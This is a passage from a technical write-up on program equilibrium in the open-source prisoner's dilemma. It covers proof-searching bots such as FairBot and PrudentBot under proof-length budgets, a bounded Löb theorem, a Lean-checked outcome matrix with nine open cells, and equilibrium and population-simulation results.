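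The result changes again if the referee imposes the limit and FairBot's statement doesn't mention it. FairBot then cooperates because it proves that the simulator would cooperate if it had time to finish. The simulator has to run the same search and do a little extra work, so it can miss a deadline that FairBot meets. Suppose the referee allows ten seconds and counts a missing answer as D. If the simulator runs code through its own interpreter at a tenth of normal speed, it times out whenever FairBot's search takes more than one second. For searches that take between one and ten seconds, FairBot cooperates and the simulator counts as defecting with probability 1 − ε. At ε = 0.05, FairBot gets 0.15 on average and the simulator gets 3.95 (derived).

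FairBot's unexploitability guarantee doesn't cover this case, because FairBot's proof is about what its opponent returns if it runs to completion, and a referee may stop it first. The 2013 tournament's scoring rule would lower the simulator's payoff for a timeout from 4 to 3, but FairBot would still get 0. To protect itself, FairBot would have to search for a proof that its opponent returns C *within the referee's limit*. It would then defect against a simulator that is too slow, as it does when the limit is in the simulator's own code (derived).

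## What changes when proof searches have a length limit

Most of the results so far for proof-searching programs allow proofs of any length. An unlimited search never ends if there is no proof to find, so no computer could run such a program against every opponent. The programs below therefore have a proof budget k, and FairBot(k) searches only for proofs of at most k symbols. Critch counts symbols instead of lines because a single line could be too long for any computer to store.

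A length limit that is too low can hurt a program that cooperates by default, as Critch and colleagues show with CUPOD against DefectBot. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD finds no proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it easily finds a proof, defects and gets 1.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Two FairBots with no limit on proof length cooperate because Löb's theorem implies that the proofs they look for exist. The theorem doesn't limit the length of those proofs, so they might not fit within k symbols. Critch therefore reworked the theorem to keep track of proof length.

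Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n symbols", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In its simplest form, Critch's theorem is:

**If the proof system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.**

Let p(k) be "FairBot(k) cooperates with its own copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for every k. The theorem implies that both copies cooperate for every k above the threshold.

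The proof follows the one for Löb's theorem but adds a much smaller limit g, such as √k. Let Ψ(k) be the sentence "if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols, then p(k)".

| Line | Argument | Symbols needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose Ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols | g |
| 2 | The system can then prove that this proof exists | The cost of checking a proof of g symbols |
| 3 | Lines 1 and 2 combine into a proof of p(k) | The sum of the two, plus a multiple of log k, which is below k for large k |
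| 4 | So □ₖp(k) holds, and p(k) follows by assumption | |
| 5 | Lines 1 to 4 prove Ψ(k) for every large k | One proof of fixed length N |
| 6 | Inserting a particular k gives a proof of that Ψ(k) | About 2N + log k, which is below g for large k |
| 7 | Lines 5 and 6 give p(k) | |

Line 6 is the reason a large enough budget always suffices. A single general proof covers every budget, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. A million has 20 binary digits and a trillion has 40, so the budget grows far faster than the proof. This works only if the system writes numbers compactly. Textbook versions of PA write 5 as five successor symbols followed by a zero, so writing k alone would take more than k symbols. Critch therefore assumes binary notation.

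### What is known about the threshold

The theorem shows that a threshold exists, but nobody has computed it. It depends on N and on how much work it takes to check proofs. For example, if N were a million symbols and g were √k, line 6 would hold only if √k were more than about two million, so k would have to exceed about four trillion (derived). The real threshold could be much lower, because there may be a shorter proof than the one the theorem constructs.

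The computation needed to check a proof is the least certain part. Critch and colleagues assume that it is a fixed multiple of the proof's length. For their proof system S, Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. The theorem still holds, because line 2 checks only proofs whose length is a small power of log k. But the bound would make the threshold for k enormous. Even if all the constants were 1, (log₂ k)¹⁶ would stay below k only once k passed about 3 × 10³² (derived).

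FairBots with a budget below the threshold may still cooperate. Cooperation at one budget doesn't guarantee cooperation at the next, because raising k changes the program and therefore the statement it has to prove. Critch and colleagues list two open problems, which are to develop a general theory that tracks the lengths of such proofs and to use it to improve existing software. That software works out meetings between unlimited programs, and the improved version would also report the budget each search needs.

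### Unequal budgets

Suppose two FairBots have budgets m and n. The first has to prove a statement about the second, and this statement contains n. If m is 1,000 and n has 2,000 binary digits, the statement alone exceeds the first FairBot's budget, so the first defects. The second also defects, however large its budget, because it cannot prove the false statement that the first cooperates (derived).

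Long code causes the same problem. FairBot(k) defects against a version of CooperateBot padded with more than k symbols of useless instructions, because any proof about that program has to include its code. The padded CooperateBot gets 0, although it would have cooperated with anyone (derived). Critch and colleagues see this strictness as a benefit because FairBot rewards programs whose cooperation is easy to verify.

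Critch's solution is to let the budget grow with the length of the opponent's code. A program searches for proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of that code and G is an increasing function. He calls a program "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever it finds such a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other whenever both values of k exceed some threshold, even if those values are far apart and the programs have different code or are written in different languages.

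Two FairBots with fixed but different budgets should also cooperate if both budgets are large and the number of digits in each is small compared with the other budget. Budgets of a million and a trillion meet the second condition, since a trillion has only 13 digits (derived).

### Twelve programs checked in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues (November 2026) used this theory to work out the outcomes for a matrix of program pairings. All their proof-searching programs use the same budget k and proof system S, which is PA with two interchangeable symbols for the moves. They wrote the derivations in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof.

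The twelve programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, the four probing simulators TitForTatBot, DBot, OBot and EBot, the proof-searching programs FairBot, CUPOD, CIMCIC and CIMCIC's mirror image, and two trolls. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CUPOD, and DupocTrollBot with every program except FairBot. Including each program paired with itself, there are 78 pairs. The Lean proofs decide 69 and leave 9 open.

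Some of the decided results, such as (D, D) for FairBot against DefectBot and (D, C) for FairBot against CUPOD, hold for every budget. Others, such as (C, C) for two FairBots, hold only once k is large enough. The Lean proofs show that these thresholds exist but don't calculate them.

The formalization is about 159,000 lines long, and some 96,000 of those lines prove the degree-16 bound on checking proofs, where earlier work relied on an assumption. To trust the results, a reader has to trust Lean, an existing library of formal logic, and ten definitions, such as how to count the symbols in a proof. The machine check rules out mistakes in the long derivations that follow from these definitions, but it can't show that the definitions are right.

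### When one search has to prove that another fails

The outcome of a pairing can be an open question, as it is for FairBot and DBot. DBot cooperates with programs that defect against DefectBot, so it always cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates in return only if it can find a proof of at most k symbols that DBot cooperates. Any such proof has to show that FairBot's own search against DefectBot, which also covers proofs of up to k symbols, fails.

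S can prove this by checking every text of up to k symbols, but that proof is far longer than k, so FairBot needs a shorter one.

The most obvious shortcut uses the consistency of S. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S has a short proof that DefectBot defects. Combining it with a proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates would give a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k symbols. Proving Con(n) for some n slightly above k therefore shows that the search fails.

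FairBot has to prove something like this. If S had a contradiction slightly shorter than k, it would have a proof of every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot's search would succeed. So any proof that the search fails also shows that S has no such contradiction. The outcome when FairBot meets DBot therefore depends on whether Con(k) has a proof of about k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem, and as far as they know it is unsolved.

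### A program that defeats its own search

One might expect S to be able to prove a search's failure in no more symbols than the search allowed. Duclaux and colleagues show that this isn't always possible, using a program they call AntiBot:

```
AntiBot(k), given opponent:
    if some proof of at most k symbols shows "AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k)":
        return C
    return D
```

When AntiBot meets its own copy, the argument goes as follows.

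1. Suppose the search succeeds. S is sound, so AntiBot defects. But a successful search makes AntiBot cooperate, which is a contradiction, so the search fails.
2. Because the search fails, AntiBot defects. The statement it was looking for is therefore true.
3. Suppose that S could prove, within k symbols, what a program does after any failed search of budget k. It would then have a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects, which is exactly what AntiBot was looking for. The search would have succeeded, contradicting step 1.

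S can still prove that AntiBot defects, but the proof is longer than k symbols. AntiBot alone doesn't determine the outcome when FairBot meets DefectBot, because AntiBot searches for a proof about itself, while FairBot searches for one about DefectBot.

However, it puts a lower limit on the length of proofs of Con(n). Suppose AntiBot's search found a proof. S could check that proof and conclude that AntiBot cooperates, which contradicts what the proof shows. Deriving this contradiction takes roughly as many symbols as checking the proof, about k¹⁶ under the bound proved for S. So if S can prove Con(n) for n around k¹⁶, it can also prove, with a few more lines, that AntiBot's search fails and that AntiBot defects. Any proof that AntiBot defects takes more than k symbols, so the proof of Con(n) must have at least about n^(1/16) symbols (derived).

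Harvey Friedman (in unpublished work from 1979) and Pavel Pudlák (in 1986) had already proved a general bound of this kind, n^ε for some ε > 0. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) bases this bound on a sentence that means "I have no proof of at most m symbols", which is close to what AntiBot searches for.

There is also an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reports that systems such as PA can prove Con(n) in a number of symbols polynomial in n, far fewer than listing every text would take. The proof uses a formula defining truth for statements of limited complexity to show that short proofs lead only to true statements.

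The two limits are too far apart to settle the open cells. If k is a million, a proof of Con(k) with √k symbols is 1,000 symbols long and fits easily, but one with k² symbols is a trillion symbols long and doesn't fit.

Pudlák reports much closer upper and lower bounds for systems that let a proof name an object once it has shown that the object exists. In these systems, proofs of Con(n) need at least a constant multiple of n/log² n symbols, and for certain theories a constant multiple of n is enough. Bounds this close still wouldn't determine FairBot's move, because they could allow a shortest proof of either k/2 symbols, which fits its budget, or 2k symbols, which doesn't. The answer could therefore depend on details such as how the system counts symbols (derived).

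### EBot and DBot against FairBot

EBot makes up to three tests, the last of which uses the naive simulator:

```
EBot(opponent):
    if opponent(DefectBot) = C: return D
    if opponent(CooperateBot) = C: return C
    if opponent(NaiveSimulator) = C: return C
    return D
```

When EBot plays FairBot, it first runs FairBot on DefectBot and gets D, so it continues. It then runs FairBot on CooperateBot. If k is large enough, it gets C and cooperates.

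FairBot searches for a proof that EBot cooperates. The part of the proof about CooperateBot is easy, because FairBot's search against CooperateBot succeeds and S can prove this by giving the proof that the search finds. The part about DefectBot raises the same problem as before. EBot would defect if FairBot cooperated with DefectBot, so any proof that EBot cooperates must also show that FairBot's search against DefectBot fails.

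DBot and EBot both cooperate with FairBot whatever the answer to the consistency problem. If a proof of that cooperation fits within FairBot's length limit, FairBot finds it and the outcome is (C, C). Otherwise FairBot defects and the outcome is (D, C), so FairBot gets 4 and the simulator gets 0.

With unlimited proofs in PA, this uncertainty disappears. PA cannot prove that FairBot's search against DefectBot fails, so it cannot prove that EBot or DBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot therefore defects against both, and both outcomes are (D, C). Switching FairBot's search to PA+1 wouldn't help, because its search against DefectBot would then also be in PA+1, and proving that this search fails would take PA+2 (derived).

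A larger budget doesn't solve the problem either. Doubling k doubles the room for FairBot's proof, but also doubles the length of the proofs that its search against DefectBot has to rule out. A larger budget can help against CupodTrollBot, which runs its own search and cooperates with FairBot only after failing to prove that FairBot's text is identical to CUPOD's. If FairBot's budget is sufficiently larger than CupodTrollBot's, FairBot can prove that this search fails, and both cooperate (derived). In the published matrix, both have the same budget, so the cell is open.

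This solution might not work if the two programs used different proof systems. If CupodTrollBot searched in PA+1 and FairBot in PA, FairBot would need a short proof in PA that PA+1 has no short contradiction. The polynomial limit that Pudlák reports covers a system's proofs about its own consistency, but not its proofs about a stronger system's consistency (derived).

### The nine open cells

In all nine open cells, FairBot or CIMCIC faces an opponent that cooperates because a search fails. The following table lists FairBot's or CIMCIC's move first.

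| Pairing | Number of cells | If no proof is short enough | If one is |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot or CIMCIC with DBot, EBot or CupodTrollBot | 6 | (D, C) | (C, C) |
| CIMCIC with DupocTrollBot | 1 | (D, C) | (C, C) |
| CIMCIC with CUPOD | 1 | (D, C) | (C, C) or (D, D) |
| FairBot with CIMCIC's mirror image | 1 | (D, C) | (C, C) or (D, D) |

The last two rows have a third possible outcome because the opponent could also find a short proof. Both programs cooperate if CIMCIC can prove that its own cooperation implies CUPOD's, and both defect if CUPOD can prove that CIMCIC defects. Exchanging C and D turns one of these two meetings into the other, so solving one also solves the other (derived).

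Duclaux and colleagues fill in the open cells by assuming that no proof fits within the length limit, which they label a convention, not a result. For FairBot against DBot and EBot, the convention agrees with the theory without a length limit.

If proving Con(k) always takes many more than k symbols, the convention is correct for all nine cells. If it takes far fewer than k, FairBot cooperates with DBot and EBot (derived). The answer could also vary with k, since no known result rules out a short enough proof for some budgets but not others.

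### PrudentBot with a budget

When proof searches have no length limit, PrudentBot uses the stronger system PA+1 for its second search, which looks for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether a length-limited PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues defined one that runs both searches in S with the same budget k, and worked out how it plays against each of the twelve programs, DIMCID and a copy of itself.

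Against FairBot, PrudentBot's second search needs the same short proof that FairBot needs against DBot. If no proof is short enough, PrudentBot defects. FairBot then cannot prove that PrudentBot cooperates, so it also defects, giving (D, D). If a short enough proof exists, the Löb argument leads to (C, C), as in the unlimited theory. CIMCIC and a copy of PrudentBot also defect against DefectBot only because a search fails, so the same two outcomes are possible when PrudentBot plays either of them.

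Six of the fourteen results depend on the length of such proofs. PrudentBot's move comes first, and the last three unlimited results are derived.

| Opponent | Unlimited proofs | Limited, if no proof is short enough | Limited, if one is |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | (C, C) | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| CIMCIC | (C, C) | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| Its own copy | (C, C) | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| EBot | (D, C) | (D, C) | (C, C) |
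| CUPOD | (D, C) | (D, C) | (D, D) |
| CIMCIC's mirror image | (D, C) | (D, C) | (D, D) |

PrudentBot's other eight results are definite. It gets (D, C) against CooperateBot, DBot and the two trolls, all of which fail its second test by cooperating with DefectBot. It gets (D, D) against DefectBot, DIMCID, TitForTatBot and OBot. TitForTatBot and OBot defect because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

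EBot also runs PrudentBot on CooperateBot, but PrudentBot passes another of EBot's tests by cooperating with the naive simulator. The simulator always copies DefectBot's defection, so PrudentBot can prove that the simulator defects against DefectBot without proving that a search fails. EBot therefore cooperates with PrudentBot.

If no proof is short enough, the length-limited PrudentBot defects against all fourteen opponents, just as DefectBot does. It still earns more than DefectBot, because EBot, CUPOD and CIMCIC's mirror image cooperate with it and defect against DefectBot. But it no longer cooperates with copies of itself, which it was partly designed to do.

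Short proofs would restore that cooperation, but they would also let opponents such as CUPOD prove that PrudentBot defects. PrudentBot's payoff against CUPOD would then fall from 4 to 1.

Giving PrudentBot's second search a longer limit K, instead of a stronger proof system, might solve the problem without settling the open question. Con(k) has a proof of length polynomial in k, so if K is some fixed power of k, the search can prove that a FairBot with budget k defects against DefectBot. A copy of PrudentBot also passes this test, because it defects against DefectBot when its first search, still limited to k, fails.

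The rest of the argument requires S to prove in general that the longer search succeeds, so that FairBot doesn't have to write out that proof within its own budget. S should be able to do this, since the method for constructing the proof is the same for every k. This PrudentBot would then cooperate with FairBot and with its own copies once k is large enough. This result was derived but not checked in Lean.

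## The complete matrix and what it implies for choosing a program

The table below shows how nine programs play against each other, with no limit on the length of proofs. Each cell gives the row program's move and then the column program's, so DC means (D, C). An ε means that the program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise defects. "Prudent (θ)" is the threshold form of PrudentBot, with θ above 0 and at most 1 − ε.

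| | Clique | Fair | CIMCIC | Prudent (strict) | Prudent (θ) | Naive | Grounded | TitForTat | EBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | CC P | DD P | DD P | DD P | DD P | DD † | Dε † | DD † | DD † |
| **FairBot** | DD P | CC M | CC M | CC ? | CC ? | CC † | CC P | CC M | DC ? |
| **CIMCIC** | DD P | CC M | CC M | CC ? | CC ? | CC † | CC P | CC M | DC ? |
| **PrudentBot (strict)** | DD P | CC ? | CC ? | CC ? | CC ? | CC † | Dε P | DD M | DC ? |
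| **PrudentBot (θ)** | DD P | CC ? | CC ? | CC ? | CC ? | CC † | CC P | DD M | DC ? |
| **Naive simulator** | DD † | CC † | CC † | CC † | CC † | none P | CC P | CC † | CC † |
| **Grounded simulator** | εD † | CC P | CC P | εD P | CC P | CC P | CC P | CC † | ≈CC † |
| **TitForTatBot** | DD † | CC M | CC M | DD M | DD M | CC † | CC † | CC M | DC M |
| **EBot** | DD † | CD ? | CD ? | CD ? | CD ? | CC † | ≈CC † | CD M | CC M |

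| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | Published result |
| M | Machine-checked result, for programs that share a large enough proof budget |
| † | Derived from the programs' definitions |
| ? | Open for programs that share a proof budget. The entry is the result without a length limit |

Duclaux and colleagues checked only one form of PrudentBot, but the two forms act alike against any opponent that doesn't randomize. Oesterheld's result for two grounded simulators holds even if one of the two values of ε is 0, so it also covers the naive simulator against the grounded one.

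EBot's cells with the two simulators are new here. The naive simulator defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, so it passes EBot's tests and both programs cooperate. The grounded simulator fails the DefectBot test with probability ε, in which case EBot defects. The grounded simulator cooperates with probability 1 − ε + ε², the same as against DBot.

The nine programs form 45 pairings, counting each program with its own copy. Without a length limit, 27 of these end in (C, C). The other 18 fall short for one of five reasons:

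- CliqueBot compares texts, so it defects against all eight other programs.
- Four cells would need a proof that some search fails. These are EBot's meetings with FairBot, CIMCIC and the two forms of PrudentBot.
- TitForTatBot defects against programs that exploit CooperateBot, which include EBot and both forms of PrudentBot.
- The grounded simulator sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. This always fails strict PrudentBot's test, and it fails EBot's test with probability ε.
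- Two naive simulators never return a move.

### Which pairs are equilibria

Theorem 1 in Oesterheld's note covers FairBot, CIMCIC, the grounded simulator and PrudentBot with threshold θ. It assumes that 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε. Under these assumptions, any two of these programs, including two copies of the same one, cooperate with each other and form a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

The second half of the theorem holds because no program can earn more than 3 against any of the four. Three of them are unexploitable, and the grounded simulator's ε is low enough to impose the same limit. A program that reaches (C, C) earns 3, so it is a best reply. All ten pairings of the four programs are therefore equilibria.

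The naive simulator can join this group if only one player submits it. It copies its opponent's move, so its opponent also earns at most 3. Strict PrudentBot can join too if nobody submits the grounded simulator (derived).

TitForTatBot doesn't belong in the group. No program in the table earns more than 3 against it, but OBot, which isn't in the table, can exploit it. So a pair of programs can be an equilibrium within a fixed list and stop being one when the list grows. Oesterheld's theorem avoids this problem because it covers switches to any program.

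The matrix assumes that proof searches have no length limit. This matters for the three of the ten pairings in which PrudentBot meets FairBot, CIMCIC or a copy of itself. Barasz and colleagues wrote in 2014 that their theorems would also hold for length-limited programs "with the right parameters". In 2022, Critch and colleagues said it was unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to prove this for every such program.

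The open cells leave these three pairings in doubt when both of PrudentBot's searches have the same budget as its opponent's. If they end in (D, D), they are not equilibria either, because a player facing PrudentBot could switch to the grounded simulator and earn 3 instead of 1 (derived).

The outcomes of the other seven pairings can be established without proving that a search fails, so the open question doesn't affect them. Every outcome in the grounded simulator's row is settled.

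### Payoffs in a mixed population

Barasz and colleagues show that no program does best against every opponent. For any program X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X earns at most 1 against this opponent, while any other program earns at least 3. A player therefore has to choose a program with some mixture of opponents in mind.

Suppose a large population contains equal shares of CliqueBot, FairBot, strict PrudentBot and a grounded simulator with ε = 0.05, and each program plays a randomly chosen member. All the CliqueBots have the same text, so they earn 3 against each other. A CliqueBot earns 1 against FairBot or PrudentBot and 1.15 against the grounded simulator. Its average payoff across the population is about 1.54.

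The first column of the following table gives all four averages, and the others change PrudentBot's threshold or the open cells (derived).

| | Strict PrudentBot | θ = 0.95 | Strict, open cells (D, D) | θ = 0.95, open cells (D, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| FairBot | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| PrudentBot | 2.04 | 2.50 | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| Grounded simulator | 1.98 | 2.49 | 1.98 | 2.49 |

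FairBot does best in the first column because it cooperates with everything except CliqueBot. Strict PrudentBot and the grounded simulator each lose almost half a point on average because they fail to cooperate with each other.

Lowering PrudentBot's threshold to 0.95 fixes this without reducing anyone's payoff. A threshold of 0.9 gives the same payoffs and avoids the borderline case θ = 1 − ε.

If no proof is short enough to be found, as the third column supposes, PrudentBot's matches against FairBot and against copies of itself end in (D, D). Strict PrudentBot then earns the same as DefectBot would in its place, and FairBot's lead over the grounded simulator almost disappears.

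In the last column the grounded simulator is clearly ahead, because it is the only one of the four that cooperates with both FairBot and PrudentBot. Which program a player should prefer can therefore depend on an unsolved question about proof lengths. These figures leave out the computation each program needs, which would count against a simulator that has to run its opponents' proof searches.

CliqueBot comes third or fourth in all four columns, but its rank depends on its share of the population. Under the first column's assumptions, with the other three programs equally common, CliqueBot overtakes FairBot once it makes up more than about 49% of the population. If half the CliqueBots used one text and half used another, CliqueBot's average in the original population would fall from 1.54 to 1.29 (derived).

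### Equilibria among eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues analysed a game in which players choose programs, possibly at random, from a fixed library. The library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, the probing simulators TitForTatBot, DBot, OBot and EBot, and the proof-searching programs FairBot and CUPOD. The payoffs below are theirs plus 1, to match the rest of the calculations.

Some equilibria form continuous ranges, so the paper's count of 21 includes only the corner points, from which all the others can be obtained by averaging. These corner points fall into three separate groups.

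| Group | Corner points | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 2.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 1 |

In the partly cooperative equilibrium, both players choose CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. In the full-defection group, each player either always chooses DefectBot or chooses DefectBot with probability 2/3 and OBot with probability 1/3.

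The 16 cooperative corner points come from four strategies, since each player can use any of the four.

| CooperateBot | FairBot | TitForTatBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |

FairBot appears in all four, so both players use it with probability at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium. No other program in the library appears in all four.

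A short calculation shows why the other two cooperators need it (derived). Suppose a player uses CooperateBot with probability c and TitForTatBot otherwise.

1. An opponent who submits DefectBot earns 4 against CooperateBot and 1 against TitForTatBot, or 1 + 3c on average. This exceeds the 3 from cooperating unless c is at most 2/3.
2. An opponent who submits OBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 4 against TitForTatBot, or 4 − c on average. This exceeds 3 unless c is 1.

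No value of c satisfies both conditions. FairBot solves the problem because it defects against both DefectBot and OBot.

FairBot's special position therefore depends on OBot being in the library and on which cooperative programs the library leaves out. Without OBot, two TitForTatBots would be an equilibrium among the remaining seven programs (derived). The twelve-program version adds CIMCIC, and two CIMCICs are an equilibrium.

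The library contains no CliqueBot either. Two CliqueBots would form another fully cooperative equilibrium without FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues correctly note, in defense of their small library, that strictly dominated programs, which always earn less than some alternative, don't affect the equilibria. But CliqueBot isn't strictly dominated, because no other program does as well against a CliqueBot (derived).

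### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so we can't predict cooperation from the count alone. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which a program's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. All 1,000 of their randomly drawn starting populations ended in full cooperation.

FairBot survived in every run, with a final share between about 15% and 100%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside it in 955 runs, because the three programs cooperate with each other and earn the same. FairBot was the only survivor in just 8 runs.

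The simulation was repeated with other libraries, and with the main library on the assumption that FairBot can find short proofs that DBot and EBot cooperate.

| Library | Runs that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven programs, without CUPOD | 1,000 |
| Main library of eight | 1,000 |
| Ten programs, with the two trolls | 975 |
| Twelve programs, with the trolls, CIMCIC and CIMCIC's mirror image | 1,000 |
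| Main library, assuming short proofs | 959 |

The trolls affect the outcome because DupocTrollBot cooperates with DefectBot but defects against FairBot, which helps DefectBot while FairBot is still rare. In a population of mostly DefectBots and OBots, a few FairBots gain only when they meet each other, so they spread extremely slowly. In 23 of the ten-program runs, the population was still at full defection when the simulation stopped.

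Surprisingly, the assumption about short proofs lets FairBot cooperate with DBot and EBot instead of exploiting them, and 41 populations then remained stuck at full defection. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that their results don't depend on the answer to the open question. This is fair for the existence of cooperative equilibria but slightly too strong for the simulations.

With large budgets, CliqueBot differs from DefectBot only in cooperating with its own copy, so its share must grow relative to DefectBot's whenever both are present. Some populations might therefore end up cooperating as CliqueBots instead of FairBots (derived).

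PrudentBot is also missing from all these libraries. Critch and colleagues suggested that PrudentBots might drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. If a few PrudentBots join a population with a share c of CooperateBots and the rest FairBots, then with unlimited proofs each PrudentBot earns 4 against CooperateBot and 3 against FairBot, or 3 + c on average, so PrudentBots spread at CooperateBot's expense.

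If programs share a budget and no proof is short enough, PrudentBot earns only 1 against FairBot. Its average is then 1 + 3c, where c is the share of CooperateBots in the population. This is the same as DefectBot's average, and it exceeds 3 only if CooperateBots make up more than two thirds of the population. Whether PrudentBots could have the suggested effect therefore depends on the open cells (derived).

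All these results assume that programs can read each other's code exactly. Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations in which a program receives only a list of probabilities, one for each of the eight programs it might face. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with is at least a threshold α. The amount of information ranges from 0, where the list reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the opponent.

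In one version, the list tends to confuse programs that behave alike. With α at 0.8, every population defected when the information level was 0.47 and cooperated fully when it was 0.48. With α at 1, full cooperation required exact knowledge of the opponent. A cautious program therefore needs accurate knowledge of its opponent's code to benefit from the cooperative cells in the matrix.

### Adding a program to the matrix

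A new program's row can be worked out in six steps.

1. Find its moves against CooperateBot and DefectBot. These settle TitForTatBot's move against it and supply most of what EBot and PrudentBot test.
2. Check that every meeting ends. If a chain of simulations returns to the same two programs, each round needs some chance of stopping.
3. For each proof search, write down the statement it looks for. If the statement is false, the search fails. If the statement would be true whenever it had a proof, and PA can prove this, Löb's theorem supplies the proof. If it is true only because another search fails, PA cannot prove it, and the cell is usually open when the programs share a budget.
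4. If either program randomizes, work out the probabilities of both moves, using fresh random numbers for each simulated run.
5. Pair the program with its own copy and then with a copy whose text is slightly different.
6. Look for opponents outside the table that could exploit it.

Step 3 can be automated for modal agents such as FairBot and PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that how two modal agents play against each other depends only on their logical formulas, and two of them wrote software that computes the moves. Critch and colleagues describe the software as fast enough for tournaments between dozens of modal agents.

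The same kind of calculation works by hand in small cases. It starts at level 0, where every proof search succeeds. At each higher level, a search succeeds if the statement it looks for was true at all lower levels. PrudentBot's search in PA+1 ignores level 0. Simulating programs respond to the moves at their own level. After a few levels the moves stop changing, and these are the moves the programs actually play.

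For example, JustBot, another program from the 2014 paper, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. Its move against EBot depends on how FairBot plays against DefectBot, because EBot runs that test.

| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | EBot against FairBot | JustBot against EBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D | C |
| 1 | D | C | D |
| 2 and above | D | C | D |

At level 0, FairBot's search succeeds and it cooperates with DefectBot, so EBot defects against FairBot. From level 1 on, FairBot defects against DefectBot and EBot cooperates with FairBot. But JustBot cooperates only if EBot cooperated with FairBot at every lower level, including level 0, so JustBot defects. EBot cooperates with JustBot because JustBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot. JustBot and EBot therefore reach (D, C), as FairBot and EBot do (derived).

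With unlimited proofs, the rest of JustBot's row also matches FairBot's, and Barasz and colleagues point out that no modal agent can exploit JustBot. The two programs differ against an opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text (Step 6). This opponent defects against JustBot, which cooperates, so the opponent earns 4. Against FairBot it cooperates and earns 3.
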